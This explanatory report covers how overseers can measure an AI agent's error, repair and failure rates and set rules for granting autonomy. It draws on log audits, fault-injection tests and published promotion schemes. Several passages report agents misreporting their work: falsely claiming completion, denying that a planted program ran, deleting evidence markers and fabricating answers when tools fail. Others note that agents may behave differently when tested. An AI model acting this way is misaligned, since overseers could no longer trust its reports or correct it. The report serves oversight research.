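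Capture-recapture estimates also tend to be too low in software inspection. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say this is because software development does not fully meet the method's assumptions, and they propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial. B's overseer should therefore treat 38 as a low estimate.

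Most of the evaluations that Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed recommend a jackknife model, which allows some faults to be harder to find than others. With two reviewers, its simplest version takes the total number of different repairs they found and adds half the number that only one of them found. The first reviewer found 15 repairs that the second missed, and the second found four that the first missed, so the estimate is 34 + 9.5, or about 44.

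No such model can account for repairs that neither reviewer can recognise. Suppose the 1,000 actions contained 50 repairs, 12 of them corrections to payments in the wrong currency, and neither reviewer knew which currency each customer used. Their lists would be unchanged, so the formula would still give 38 repairs, but the true capture rate would be 8%.

Pairing a person with a language model may not solve the problem. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) assumes that people and models tend to make the same mistakes when a task is ambiguous, and uses human annotators' mistakes to estimate how many of a model's mistakes come from the task itself. If that assumption is right, a vague definition of an error would mislead both reviewers.

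The overseer can test whether the reviewers tend to miss the same repairs by planting repairs in copies of the logs. Each planted repair consists of a wrong action and a later correction, with matching tool results. In the original example, the first reviewer appeared to find 79% of repairs and the second 50%. If they missed repairs independently, both would miss about four of 40 planted ones. If both miss the same 12, they find only 70% between them, and the 34 real repairs they found suggest a total of about 49.

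The planted repairs should vary in how easy they are to notice. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested automated reviewers by inserting several kinds of error into scientific manuscripts. Some errors made a number in the abstract contradict a table, while others reversed a conclusion but left its supporting text unchanged. A log test could similarly include errors that trigger an error message and errors that can be found only by comparing the work with the user's request. The test will still miss any kind of mistake that the overseer did not think to plant.

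Planted errors can also reveal a reviewer that approves nearly everything. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), a model checked data that researchers had deliberately corrupted. It caught one of ten wrong publication dates and none of the 40 cells with swapped entries. For those cells, it cited page numbers as evidence that the entries were correct. Current models would probably do better, but a reviewer's citations still need checking.

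### Automated reviewers

A language model can read far more logs than a person can, but its mistakes can add up to a large bias in the estimate. Auditors can measure these mistakes with recall, the share of real repairs that the model flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are right.

A model with excellent recall can still get the total wrong. In the translation study, a panel of models flagged 97.4% of the errors that the author had marked, but only 64.5% of its flags were correct. The author had found 190 errors in the 500 items, so the panel must have flagged about 287, or about 50% more.

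The lenient model that matched claims to logs in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* was biased in the other direction. Its judgments differed from the human coder's on 44 of 99 claims, and in 37 of those it credited the agent when the coder did not. An overseer who used such a model to match repairs to reports would probably overestimate the capture rate.

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built to find false or unsupported claims in work reports, did much better on its own task. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The instructions made a large difference. A baseline that used the same model, GPT-6 Astra, with a simple request to find unfaithful claims caught 60% of them, compared with FaithDetector's 87%. The scores exclude claims that human annotators could not settle.

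These results come from different models judging different material, and neither study asked a model to find repairs. An overseer therefore has to measure an automated reviewer's accuracy on B's own logs. Dubois and colleagues recommend repeating the test whenever the reviewing model changes.

Their guide also explains why simple searches are inadequate. It lists phrases such as "Wait" and "on second thought" as signs of self-correction, but an agent can reverse a bad edit without writing any of them. In the guide's example, a keyword search for refusals missed many because models worded them in different ways.

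Models can also overlook events in the middle of long logs. Dubois and colleagues suggest dividing the log into smaller pieces, but that could separate an error at step 3 from its repair at step 60. A better way to find repairs may be to have the model list every change to each file or customer record, then check each list for reversals.

### Correcting an automated count

The overseer can combine the model's broad coverage with a small number of careful human checks. This requires checking some of the actions that the model did not flag as well as some that it did:

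estimated repairs = (flagged actions × share of checked flags that are right) + (unflagged actions × share of checked ones that contain a repair)

Suppose a model reads all 10,000 of B's actions and flags 475 as repaired errors. People check 100 of the flags and find that 72 are right, which suggests 342 real repairs among the 475. They also check 500 of the 9,525 unflagged actions and find two repairs. That rate of 0.4% suggests another 38 repairs, for an estimated total of 380.

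The unflagged actions cause most of the uncertainty. Two repairs in 500 actions are compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 1.5%, so the model could have missed between 10 and 140 repairs. That puts the total between about 330 and 490. People would need to check more of the unflagged actions to narrow that range, even though they would find very few repairs.

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, applied this correction to real coding sessions. They had 893 episodes in which an agent edited code, where an episode runs from one human prompt to the next. Their automated rules labelled 25.1% of these as ending without any independent check after the last edit. Khan then examined 30 episodes with each label. He agreed with 25 of the 30 "unverified" labels and 29 of the 30 "verified" ones:

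0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 23.4%

The 95% interval is wide, from 17.1% to 35.7%, largely because 30 episodes per label is a small sample. All the sessions came from Khan's own workstation, so the figure is weak evidence about other developers.

The human checks changed the definition as well as the estimate. The first version of the rules labelled 42.1% of episodes as unverified. Khan then reviewed his own judgements and realised that he had not counted short commands that load the changed code, although agents often used them as a test. An audit of repairs will probably find similar cases, and the overseer should then update the definition and reapply it to every log. The final accuracy check should use logs that were not used to revise the definition.

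### What the logs cannot show

Even perfect reviewers can find only the repairs that left a trace in the logs, so the audit will tend to underestimate the number of repairs and overestimate the capture rate.

Some corrections happen in reasoning that the log does not contain. Only 11.5% of the sessions behind *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* included any recorded reasoning, and in the typical session that did, the entries were 40 characters long, which suggests they were summaries. The missing reasoning matters less when deciding whether to give an agent irreversible tools, since corrections made before the agent acts would still prevent errors.

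Retries hidden by the scaffold are more worrying because the first attempt may have had an effect. The overseer can look for them in other systems' records. If a payment provider received two requests and B's log shows one, the scaffold probably sent the second. The log should also record results separately from requests. Khan and Kumar K S found that 40 of 3,548 requested edits never succeeded, and a log containing only requests would show those 40 as completed too.

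Some monitoring tools also cut off each log after the first 2 MiB. In the same sessions, 48.1% of the recorded data lay beyond that limit. An overseer who read only the shortened logs would miss many late repairs in long runs, which give an agent the most opportunities to make errors.

A setting can turn off logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag that disabled both a safeguard and the recording of the traffic it would have caught. The raw conversations still existed, but reviewers received no alerts about that traffic. An auditor should check that logging was on before interpreting an empty log as a clean run.

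Agents may also remove evidence. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a data-processing task in a folder that contained a Python file with the same name as a standard module. If the agent's code loaded the wrong file, a harmless planted program ran and left a marker on the disk. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file change.

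The program ran in 62 of 90 trials. In ten of those, the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker by the end, so someone inspecting only the final folder could have concluded that nothing had happened. Only 13 of the 62 final reports mentioned the problem, and three of those 13 denied that the program had run, including one from a trial in which it had run 19 times. The external monitor preserved the evidence in every case, which shows the value of a log that the agent cannot edit. The study does not establish that the agents meant to hide anything.

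### Cost and privacy

If a reviewer needs two minutes per action, reading B's 1,000 actions takes about 33 hours, and a second reviewer doubles the time. Automated reading is cheaper but can still be expensive, because a single log may run to a million tokens and the overseer may need several attempts to get the instructions right. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the cost but argue that close reading of a few logs is worth more than additional test runs. They also expect a model to be better at looking for a specific behaviour in a log than at completing the original task.

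How precise an audit needs to be depends on the decision it informs. If B's overseer had audited only 250 actions and found ten repairs, one of them in the reports, the interval for the capture rate would be about 2% to 40%. Even the upper end is below the 47.5% that B needs for the wider permissions, so this smaller audit would be enough to refuse them. But it would be far too small to estimate how often B makes rare and dangerous errors.

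Privacy is harder to manage because the details that make a log useful to an auditor may also be confidential. In the sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, 16 of 45 logs contained text that looked like passwords or access keys. Agents had repeated it in their messages and passed it into commands. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the logs.

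Removing too much can hide the errors. If a redaction tool replaces every customer's name with the same placeholder, a reviewer cannot see that B sent a message to the wrong person and then recalled it. A consistent code for each customer would preserve that evidence. Khan and Kumar K S built a log that stores no message or file contents. It takes up a fifth of the original's space and can reveal later tampering, but a reviewer could not tell from it whether B had entered the right amount in a payment.

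## Testing how well an agent recovers from errors

An overseer whose logs don't record an agent's past repairs can still measure how well it recovers by using fault injection. Testers deliberately introduce errors or tool faults and see whether the agent notices and repairs them. Engineers already test other systems this way because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use.

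The tester knows how many errors they injected, so the measured recovery rate does not depend on the capture rate. The overseer can then calculate the agent's raw error rate, even if the old record contains no repairs, by rearranging the failure-rate formula to e = f ÷ (1 − r). Agent B's record correctly shows failures in 0.2% of consequential actions. If B repairs 95% of injected errors, and recovers equally well from its own, its raw error rate must be about 0.2% ÷ 0.05, or 4%.

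### Designing the test

The tester chooses faults that matter for the decision, such as timeouts, incomplete data or refused permissions, and inserts each one at a fixed point so that every agent encounters it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used 30 tasks and nine types of fault in a sandbox with real files, databases and a local web server. Each task specifies which tool call triggers the fault, and a rule determines what happens on a retry. For example, a retry clears a timeout half the time but never restores a missing file.

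The tester also has to confirm that the fault took effect. In 118 of the 2,100 faulted runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84, a fault meant to degrade a tool's output changed nothing. The published results include all these runs, so some of the correct answers may come from agents that had nothing to repair.

After the run, the tester checks the state of the environment, since the agent's own account may be wrong. Suppose a refund goes through but the tool returns a timeout. That one test needs four separate scores:

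| Score | What the tester checks |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Whether the agent looked for the refund before trying again |
| Repair | Whether the customer has exactly one refund at the end |
| Side effects | How many refunds the service issued, including any that the agent later cancelled |
| Disclosure | Whether the work report mentions the timeout and any extra refund |

An agent that issues a second refund and then cancels it would pass on repair but fail on side effects. Grading is more consistent when there is a known right answer. Two language models agreed on 67% of Kaynar and colleagues' runs when sorting them into detailed categories of behaviour, and on 94% when comparing the final answers with the correct ones.

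The tester should also record what the agent had a chance to see. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which an airline's booking tool reported success without changing the reservation. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of those 101 runs, they had already received evidence against it; in 27 they received it afterwards, and in 57 they never received any.

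An overseer should still count those 57 runs as failures to notice, because the agents could have looked up the reservation. An instruction to look up every change might help in those runs, but it would do less in the 17 where the agent already had the evidence. Agents can accept an error even when they have the evidence against it. In another test, a tool's reply gave a return flight date that conflicted with the outbound date, and agents accepted it in all 149 runs.

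### How agents recover from their own errors

Injected errors should be compared with errors that agents make on their own, and Duan and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. Their dataset covers 1,259 runs in which agents used desktop applications or websites. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every label. For each error, they recorded where it began, where the agent visibly noticed it and where the repair took effect. They also specified what would count as a repair. For example, if an agent typed text into the wrong box, the repair might be to have the right text in the right box.

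The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. They repaired 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on websites, but these rates aren't directly comparable. A different agent did the web tasks, and its records had no screenshots, so reviewers had less evidence that a repair had worked. On the desktop tasks, the rate ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both old models by late 2026 standards. Errors still open when a run ended count as unrepaired, so a higher step limit might have raised all of these figures.

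Most repairs took no more than three steps, but the slowest took 78 on desktop tasks and 48 on websites. When an agent visibly noticed and repaired an error on a desktop task, it finished the repair within two steps of noticing the error 73.3% of the time. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the agent gave no identifiable sign of noticing the error.

Duan and colleagues then paired each repaired error with every later error in the same run. Agents repaired the later error in 76.0% of pairs where both errors were of the same type, and in 47.5% of the other pairs. They suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. That may be true, but an error type that the agent has already repaired is probably one of the easier types. In each same-type pair, the agent also repeated a kind of mistake it had already corrected, so repairing an error doesn't ensure that it won't come back.

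Repairing only some of the errors did little for the final result, since one remaining error can spoil the work. Among 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some and 20.6% where they repaired none.

An overseer might want to interrupt only when the agent is unlikely to recover. Duan and colleagues built a program that predicts whether an agent will recover from an error, based on the few steps leading up to it. On the desktop tasks, it caught between 59% and 75% of the errors that agents left unrepaired, depending on the model. But the program needs the error's location as input, and finding the error is often the harder part.

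### Errors left over from earlier work

The main weakness of the agents in *FeatureArc* was failing to notice their errors. Ten coding agents extended software features over two to ten stages, each building on its own earlier code without being told whether that code had passed the hidden tests. The agents noticed the earlier error in only 50 of the stages that followed a failure, and repaired it in 34 of those 50.

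Agents noticed 5.1% of errors (d) and repaired 68% of those (s), so they repaired about 3.5% overall (r). Even if they had repaired every error they noticed, r would have been only 5.1%. These rates are per stage, so an error that survives three stages counts three times. The noticing rate is also imprecise, because a human reviewer disagreed with four of the 60 labels he checked. It could plausibly be twice as high, but agents would still have missed about nine in ten errors.

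The agents sometimes dismissed a warning. In 367 stages, their own last test failed. In 321 of these, they attributed the failure to something unrelated or already present, but they had run the same test on the starting code to check in only 23. The uncorrected errors then damaged later work. Agents passed the hidden tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and in 22.6% of those that followed a failure.

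### Damaged models and failing tools

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, injected errors into the model itself. In each faulted run, they flipped two bits in one of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Some of the damaged models produced malformed tool calls. In runs where this happened, agents completed the task 24.4% and 25.9% of the time with two Qwen models, but only 3.3% of the time with IBM's Granite. The successful agents either noticed that the intended change had not happened or compared their call with the tool's specification.

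The damaged weight stayed in place throughout, so the same faulty model had to make the repair. This makes the test harder than one in which an undamaged model makes a single mistake. Agents never recovered when the damage made them repeat one token until they reached the output limit, partly because the benchmark ended the run when a turn contained no valid action. The recovery rate might have been different with a scaffold that discarded the output and tried again.

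Agents had a better chance of recovering when tools failed. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, agents reached the correct answer in 18.9% of runs with a fault when using Llama-3.1-8B and 67.6% when using DeepSeek-V4. Whether an agent invented an answer depended more on the type of fault than on the model. When a tool returned incomplete data without an error message, agents gave a false answer in 38.3% of runs. One agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the system denied them permission to read a file, agents admitted that the data was unavailable or gave no answer in 78.1% of runs.

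Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault at the same point and changed only the tool's reply, to check that its content affected how often agents gave false answers. Agents did so in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned incomplete data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. A test that uses mostly clear error messages would therefore overstate an agent's honesty with bad data.

### When a retry causes a second error

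A retry can repair one error and cause another, such as a second payment after a lost confirmation. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested this with two simulated office tasks. When faults were frequent, an agent told to retry without checking the outcome repeated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. Software that checked the outcome before retrying cut both figures to 20%.

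On the second task, recording an invoice, the final state was correct in 96% of the runs without checks, so a tester who looked only at the final state would have missed the duplicates. The gap between 96% and 76% shows why side effects need their own score, though each figure comes from just 25 runs of one small model.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested models in 25,930 runs with six simulated services. The grader reads a ledger of everything each service did, so a double charge counts even if the agent refunds it. The best models duplicated 0.5% of actions whose confirmation was lost, because they looked for the result before trying again. When the first request was still in transit, the same check found nothing, and the models created a duplicate in 56% of runs.

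More careful checking cannot fully solve this. Li proves it by comparing a request that never arrives with one that arrives later than the agent is willing to wait. The agent sees the same thing in both cases, but retrying completes the task in the first and duplicates the action in the second. The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service recognise and ignore a repeated request. When every service accepted such keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

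When the scaffold retried actions automatically, the share of runs that completed the task without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%, because the scaffold repeated the action before the model saw the problem. In the ordinary set-up, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

Software that prevents duplicate actions may still be unable to determine whether an action took place. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed saved agent actions through software that crashed or received the same request twice. Simple versions of the software repeated an action in 117 of 200 cases, and a version with full safeguards did so in none. Xu then switched off the step that consults the outside system after a crash. The software still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 crash cases it could not determine whether the action had taken place. An overseer should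 count such cases as unresolved, since someone still has to investigate them.

### Why the recovery rates differ

The published rates range from about 3% to nearly 80%, partly because the studies count different things:

| Source | Errors | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | The agent's own, on desktop tasks | Error removed before the run ends | 54.8% of errors |
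| Duan and colleagues | The agent's own, on websites | Error removed before the run ends | 32.8% of errors |
| *FeatureArc* | Left over from an earlier stage | Earlier error repaired | About 3.5% of stages |
| Rubey and colleagues | Malformed calls by damaged models | Task completed | 3.3% to 25.9% of runs |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Failing tools | Correct final answer | 18.9% to 67.6% of runs |
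| Li | Failed, delayed or repeated requests | Task completed with no duplicate | 51% to 79% of runs |

The choice of denominator alone can greatly change an agent's recovery rate. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) defines the rate as the share of detected failures that a system repairs, and counts undetected failures separately. By that definition, the *FeatureArc* agents had a recovery rate of 68% instead of 3.5%.

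The agents also had different opportunities to notice and repair their errors. A desktop agent sees a new screenshot after every click, but a *FeatureArc* agent got no outside sign that its last stage had failed. Permissions also affected recovery. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing a file's access settings. When they lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a refused permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The model was the same, so neither figure measures its general ability to recover.

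Even a single agent's rate depends on which faults the tester includes. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered tool replies in 12 ways and tested each alteration on five agent set-ups. On average, the set-ups passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% of those with poor-quality data. At these rates, the overall pass rate would be about 88% in a deployment where nine in ten faults are of the first kind, and about 52% where nine in ten are of the second. An overseer therefore has to measure r by testing the agent with the tools, permissions and faults of its own deployment, rather than take it from a published benchmark.

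### How precise the estimate is

Suppose B repairs 95 of 100 injected errors. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, puts r between about 89% and 98% with 95% confidence. If the raw error rate is 4%, the failure rate lies between:

4% × (1 − 0.9785) ≈ 0.09%

4% × (1 − 0.8882) ≈ 0.45%

B would therefore fail between 9 and 45 times in 10,000 actions. The failure rate varies fivefold across a seemingly narrow range for r because it depends on the small share of errors that B does not repair. If B repaired 950 out of 1,000 injected errors, the range would shrink to between 15 and 26 failures in 10,000 actions.

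The smaller test puts B's failure rate under the 0.5% limit, but that assumes e is exactly 4%. The audit in the previous section estimated that B made between 250 and 510 repairs. Adding its 20 failures gives 270 to 530 errors. Combining the highest error rate with the lowest recovery rate gives a failure rate of 0.59%, over the limit. This bound is cautious, because both extremes are unlikely to be true together. An overseer with no audit could estimate e from the 0.2% failure rate and the results of the 100 tests, but the estimate would range from 1.8% to 9.3%.

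These calculations treat every injected error as independent. If the tester reuses ten tasks for ten errors each, B may tend to pass or fail all ten errors in a task together. Li corrects for this by calculating an effective sample size:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the average number per task, and ρ measures how alike the results within a task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.5, the 100 tests give about as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval for r widens to between 75% and 99%, and the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 1.0%. Repeating cases can make a study look much larger than it is. Xu's experiment, for example, had 7,513 trials on each of two computer systems, but they all came from the same 24 cases.

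### Whether injected errors resemble natural ones

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that language models often correct an error when it seems to come from someone else but overlook the identical error in their own output. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, which suggests that the models had the ability to correct themselves but did not use it. A test that injects only tool faults could therefore overestimate how well an agent repairs its own errors, though the size of the gap in current agents is uncertain.

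An agent may also miss a natural error for the same reason it made the error. If B confuses two time zones because it has the customer's location wrong, it will probably use the same wrong location when it checks the invite. If a tester instead changes the time zone in a correct invite, B still has the right location and can catch the error more easily. Testers could preserve more of the original misunderstanding by restarting the agent from real mistakes in its own logs, much as Dokme and colleagues did with recorded errors.

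An overseer can check whether injected errors resemble natural ones by comparing how often the agent repairs each, for the same type of error. Suppose agent B repaired 19 of 20 injected date errors. If reviewers of its logs find that it also repaired 18 of 20 natural ones, the test is reasonably credible for dates. If it repaired only 10 of the 20 natural ones, the overseer should use that lower rate. Log reviews miss errors that left no trace, so this comparison works best for errors that change something outside the agent.

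### Whether agents behave differently under test

Small details of a test can change how careful an agent is. Li's instructions ended by asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, the duplicate rate on faults that a simple check could resolve rose from 12% to 22%, mostly in the weaker models. He and colleagues removed a cue to look up a reservation again after changing it. The number of runs in which agents looked it up again fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number in which they relied on the false success message rose from 76 to all 115. A tester should therefore use the instructions and tool descriptions that the agent will have in real work.

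The same applies to safeguards. In one version of Li's scaffold, the model was told that the scaffold would check for an existing result before allowing a retry. When requests were still in transit, GPT-6-sol asked a person for help in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The check could not detect those requests either, so telling the model about it made the agent less safe.

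An agent might also recognise a test, perhaps because the customers' names are made up, and take more care. An overseer can look for this by comparing the agent's habits in fault-free test runs and in ordinary work. If B checks the result of 60% of its changes in the test but only 20% in real use, it will probably notice fewer errors in real use than the test predicts.

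## Setting the rule for granting and withdrawing autonomy

An overseer needs a rule for turning estimates of an agent's error and recovery rates into permissions. Three designs published between June and October 2026 include rules for promoting and demoting agents. Any of them could promote an agent whose repairs hide a high raw error rate.

### Three published promotion rules

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe an agent that learns how a particular professional works and earns autonomy one skill at a time. It begins by observing. It then writes drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, moves on to outputs that a person approves before they take effect, and finally acts alone while the person steps in only for exceptions. Promotion depends mainly on this measure:

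correction rate = outputs that a person had to correct ÷ all outputs in the window

The agent moves up if the rate is within a set limit and lower than it was three windows earlier, and if a person authorises the promotion. If there is a validated automatic quality score, enough outputs must also pass it.

This formula doesn't count errors that the agent fixes before delivery, even if they appear in a log. If reviewers corrected all 20 of agent B's failures and nothing else, B would have the same correction rate as agent A despite making 20 times as many errors.

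Unrecorded self-repairs may do little harm, because a repair made before delivery will usually still work when nobody reviews the output. The danger comes from repairs that work only while the output is still a draft. For example, an agent can try a change in a sandbox, see the result and reverse it without doing damage, but once it has full authority, the first attempt could reach customers.

An agent that needed no corrections in either window could never meet the requirement that the rate fall. Another agent could meet it by getting better at repairing errors, without making fewer of them.

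Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend monitoring the reviewer's engagement and occasionally running checks with planted cases. Those checks can expose an inattentive reviewer, but even a perfect reviewer can't see errors the agent has already removed. Automatic demotion has a similar weakness. The agent loses autonomy if its correction rate rises too far, but people examine few outputs at the highest tier, so fewer of its errors will lead to corrections.

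In August 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, proposed a broader score in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. Each agent gets up to 100 points based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy accounts for 25 points, safety, consistency and compliance for 20 each, and efficiency for 15. Every agent starts with read-only access. It needs 96 points to enter the top tier, where it has full access and people review its actions only afterwards. It loses that status if its score falls below 91.

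The efficiency measure penalizes unnecessary retries, so an agent can lose points for a visible repair but not for a hidden one. If B gets all 85 points for the other four measures, it needs 11 of the 15 efficiency points to enter the top tier. If visible retries limit it to 10, it stays in its current tier, but it would move up if a scaffold update hid those retries.

The penalty also has little to do with danger. Even with no efficiency points, B would score 85, enough for the third tier, where agents can execute and modify. The safety score has a separate minimum that good scores elsewhere cannot offset, but it covers boundaries, malicious content and the use of permitted tools. If B refunded the wrong amount with a permitted tool and then corrected it, B's safety score might not change.

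The pattern treats errors that people stop more sensibly. If operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score cannot exceed 70.

In the third design, Khan and Kumar K S propose autonomy levels for coding agents that depend on evidence for the agent's claims. An agent may hand back work without approval of each step only if it supports every claim with a check or flags the claim as unverified. Before agents may build on each other's work, at least 95% of their claims to have completed something must be supported by a check. In the 45 sessions Khan and Kumar K S studied, the figure was 42.2%.

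A check counts only if it ran after the last edit, so an agent that repairs its code has to check it again. This is a good safeguard for the repair itself, but code that needed nine repairs gets the same "verified" label as code that needed none. None of the proposed measures counts repairs. The prototype also detects only that a check ran, not whether it passed, so a failed test currently counts as support.

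| Rule | How an unrecorded self-repair counts | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | As an output that needed no correction | A pilot of output quality with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, but no test of the promotion rule |
| AWS | As a clean action, whereas a visible retry can cost points | No test results |
| Khan and Kumar K S | As verified work, if a check follows the last edit | Measurements from 45 sessions; the levels and targets are proposals |

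### How much a clean history proves

Fifty actions is a short history. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that reduces this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound shrinks slowly:

| Actions without a failure | Failure rates above this are unlikely |
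|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

AWS requires the score to stay above the threshold for an entire window. If that means 50 consecutive scores, each covering the latest 50 actions, the evidence comes from only 99 actions and cannot rule out a failure rate of 3%.

Such a window reveals little about B. With a failure rate of 0.2%, B would have no failures in about 90% of 50-action windows. If the record also included B's repairs, only 13% of windows would show no errors.

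The bound covers only events that would have reached the record. Three thousand actions without a recorded failure limit the failure rate to 0.1%, provided that the record includes every failure, but they do not limit the raw error rate. If the record shows no errors of any kind and captures at least a share q of repairs, the upper bound on e is:

3 ÷ (n × q)

With a capture rate of 10%, those 3,000 actions rule out only raw error rates above 1%. The overseer would need 30,000 actions to rule out rates above 0.1%.

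Self-driving cars raise the same problem. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) used the zero-failure calculation to work out how far the cars must drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do that. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

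*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) had already described this limit for safety-critical software. It used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. If the observer has no useful prior belief, software that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see the software run for a billion hours without failing.

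An observer can do better only with strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a simple design or experience with very similar products. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software developers usually had such evidence. Their doubt applies even more strongly to language models, whose behaviour is hard to predict from their design.

Later researchers have tried to use prior evidence without overstating it, through a method called conservative Bayesian inference. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies it to self-driving cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Of all the complete sets of prior beliefs that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives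 the least favourable result. This can reduce the testing needed, but the overseer of an agent would still have to justify the partial belief.

Even this method can be too optimistic when records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a car's safety monitor, which can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If the monitor never fails, assessors reach the same conclusion whether or not their records distinguish the two types of failure. After one failure, their conclusions can differ greatly. In one calculation, an assessor who knew the type of failure needed about 1,000 times as much further failure-free operation to regain confidence as one who didn't. With weaker prior evidence, no amount of failure-free operation was enough.

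Salako and Muhammad address this by repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that the record allows and using the lowest resulting confidence. An overseer can treat vague work reports the same way. If an agent reports "two issues" without describing them, a cautious overseer would assume that both were of whichever type counts most against the agent.

All the figures in the table assume that actions are independent, but an agent's actions within one run often aren't. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adapts conservative Bayesian inference to cases where one failure changes the chance of another. A simpler precaution is to count runs as well as actions.

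### A sample rule for agent B

The overseer could combine these points in a rule with five parts:

1. Set a separate limit for each type of action. Limit failures for most types, but limit all errors, including repaired ones, where even a brief error would be unacceptable.
2. Audit enough actions of each type to show that the agent is within the limit.
3. Count a repair in the agent's favour only if it would still work under the new permissions.
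4. Use the worst plausible value wherever evidence is missing.
5. Grant the permission for a trial period, and decide in advance what will end it.

Suppose B's overseer is considering three permissions for B: changing shared files without approval, sending messages that nobody can retract, and making payments. The earlier audit found 20 repairs in 600 file changes and 32 in 400 messages. Assume it also found one failed file change and two failed messages, which is consistent with 15 failed file changes and five failed messages in the full record.

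For messages, the raw error rate in the sample is 34 ÷ 400, or 8.5%. B made 24 of its 32 message repairs before sending and the other eight by recalling the message. Only the 24 would still work, so the recovery rate under the new permissions is 24 ÷ 34, or about 71%:

8.5% × (1 − 0.71) ≈ 2.5%

That is ten failures in 400 messages. With a sample of this size, the true rate could be as high as 4.2%.

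File changes need a different calculation because B could still undo them. B's past failure rate therefore remains a good guide, and the overseer can use all 9,000 changes instead of the sample. The fifteen failures among them give a rate of 0.17%, with an upper bound of 0.26%.

| Action | Limit | Upper bound from B's evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing shared files | 0.5% failures | 0.26% | Grant a trial |
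| Sending messages without recall | 0.5% failures | 4.2% | Keep approval |
| Putting private data in a message to the wrong customer | 0.1% errors, repaired or not | 3.6% | Keep approval and find the cause |
| Making payments | 0.1% failures | 5.8%, from 50 clean test payments | Refuse |

The limits are examples, and an organisation would set its own. The third row uses the eight private-data errors in the audited messages, all of which B caught before sending. A rule that counted only failures would leave them out. Averaging over all 10,000 actions would also mislead, because B's failure rate would then be 0.2%, and a single limit of 0.5% would allow all three permissions.

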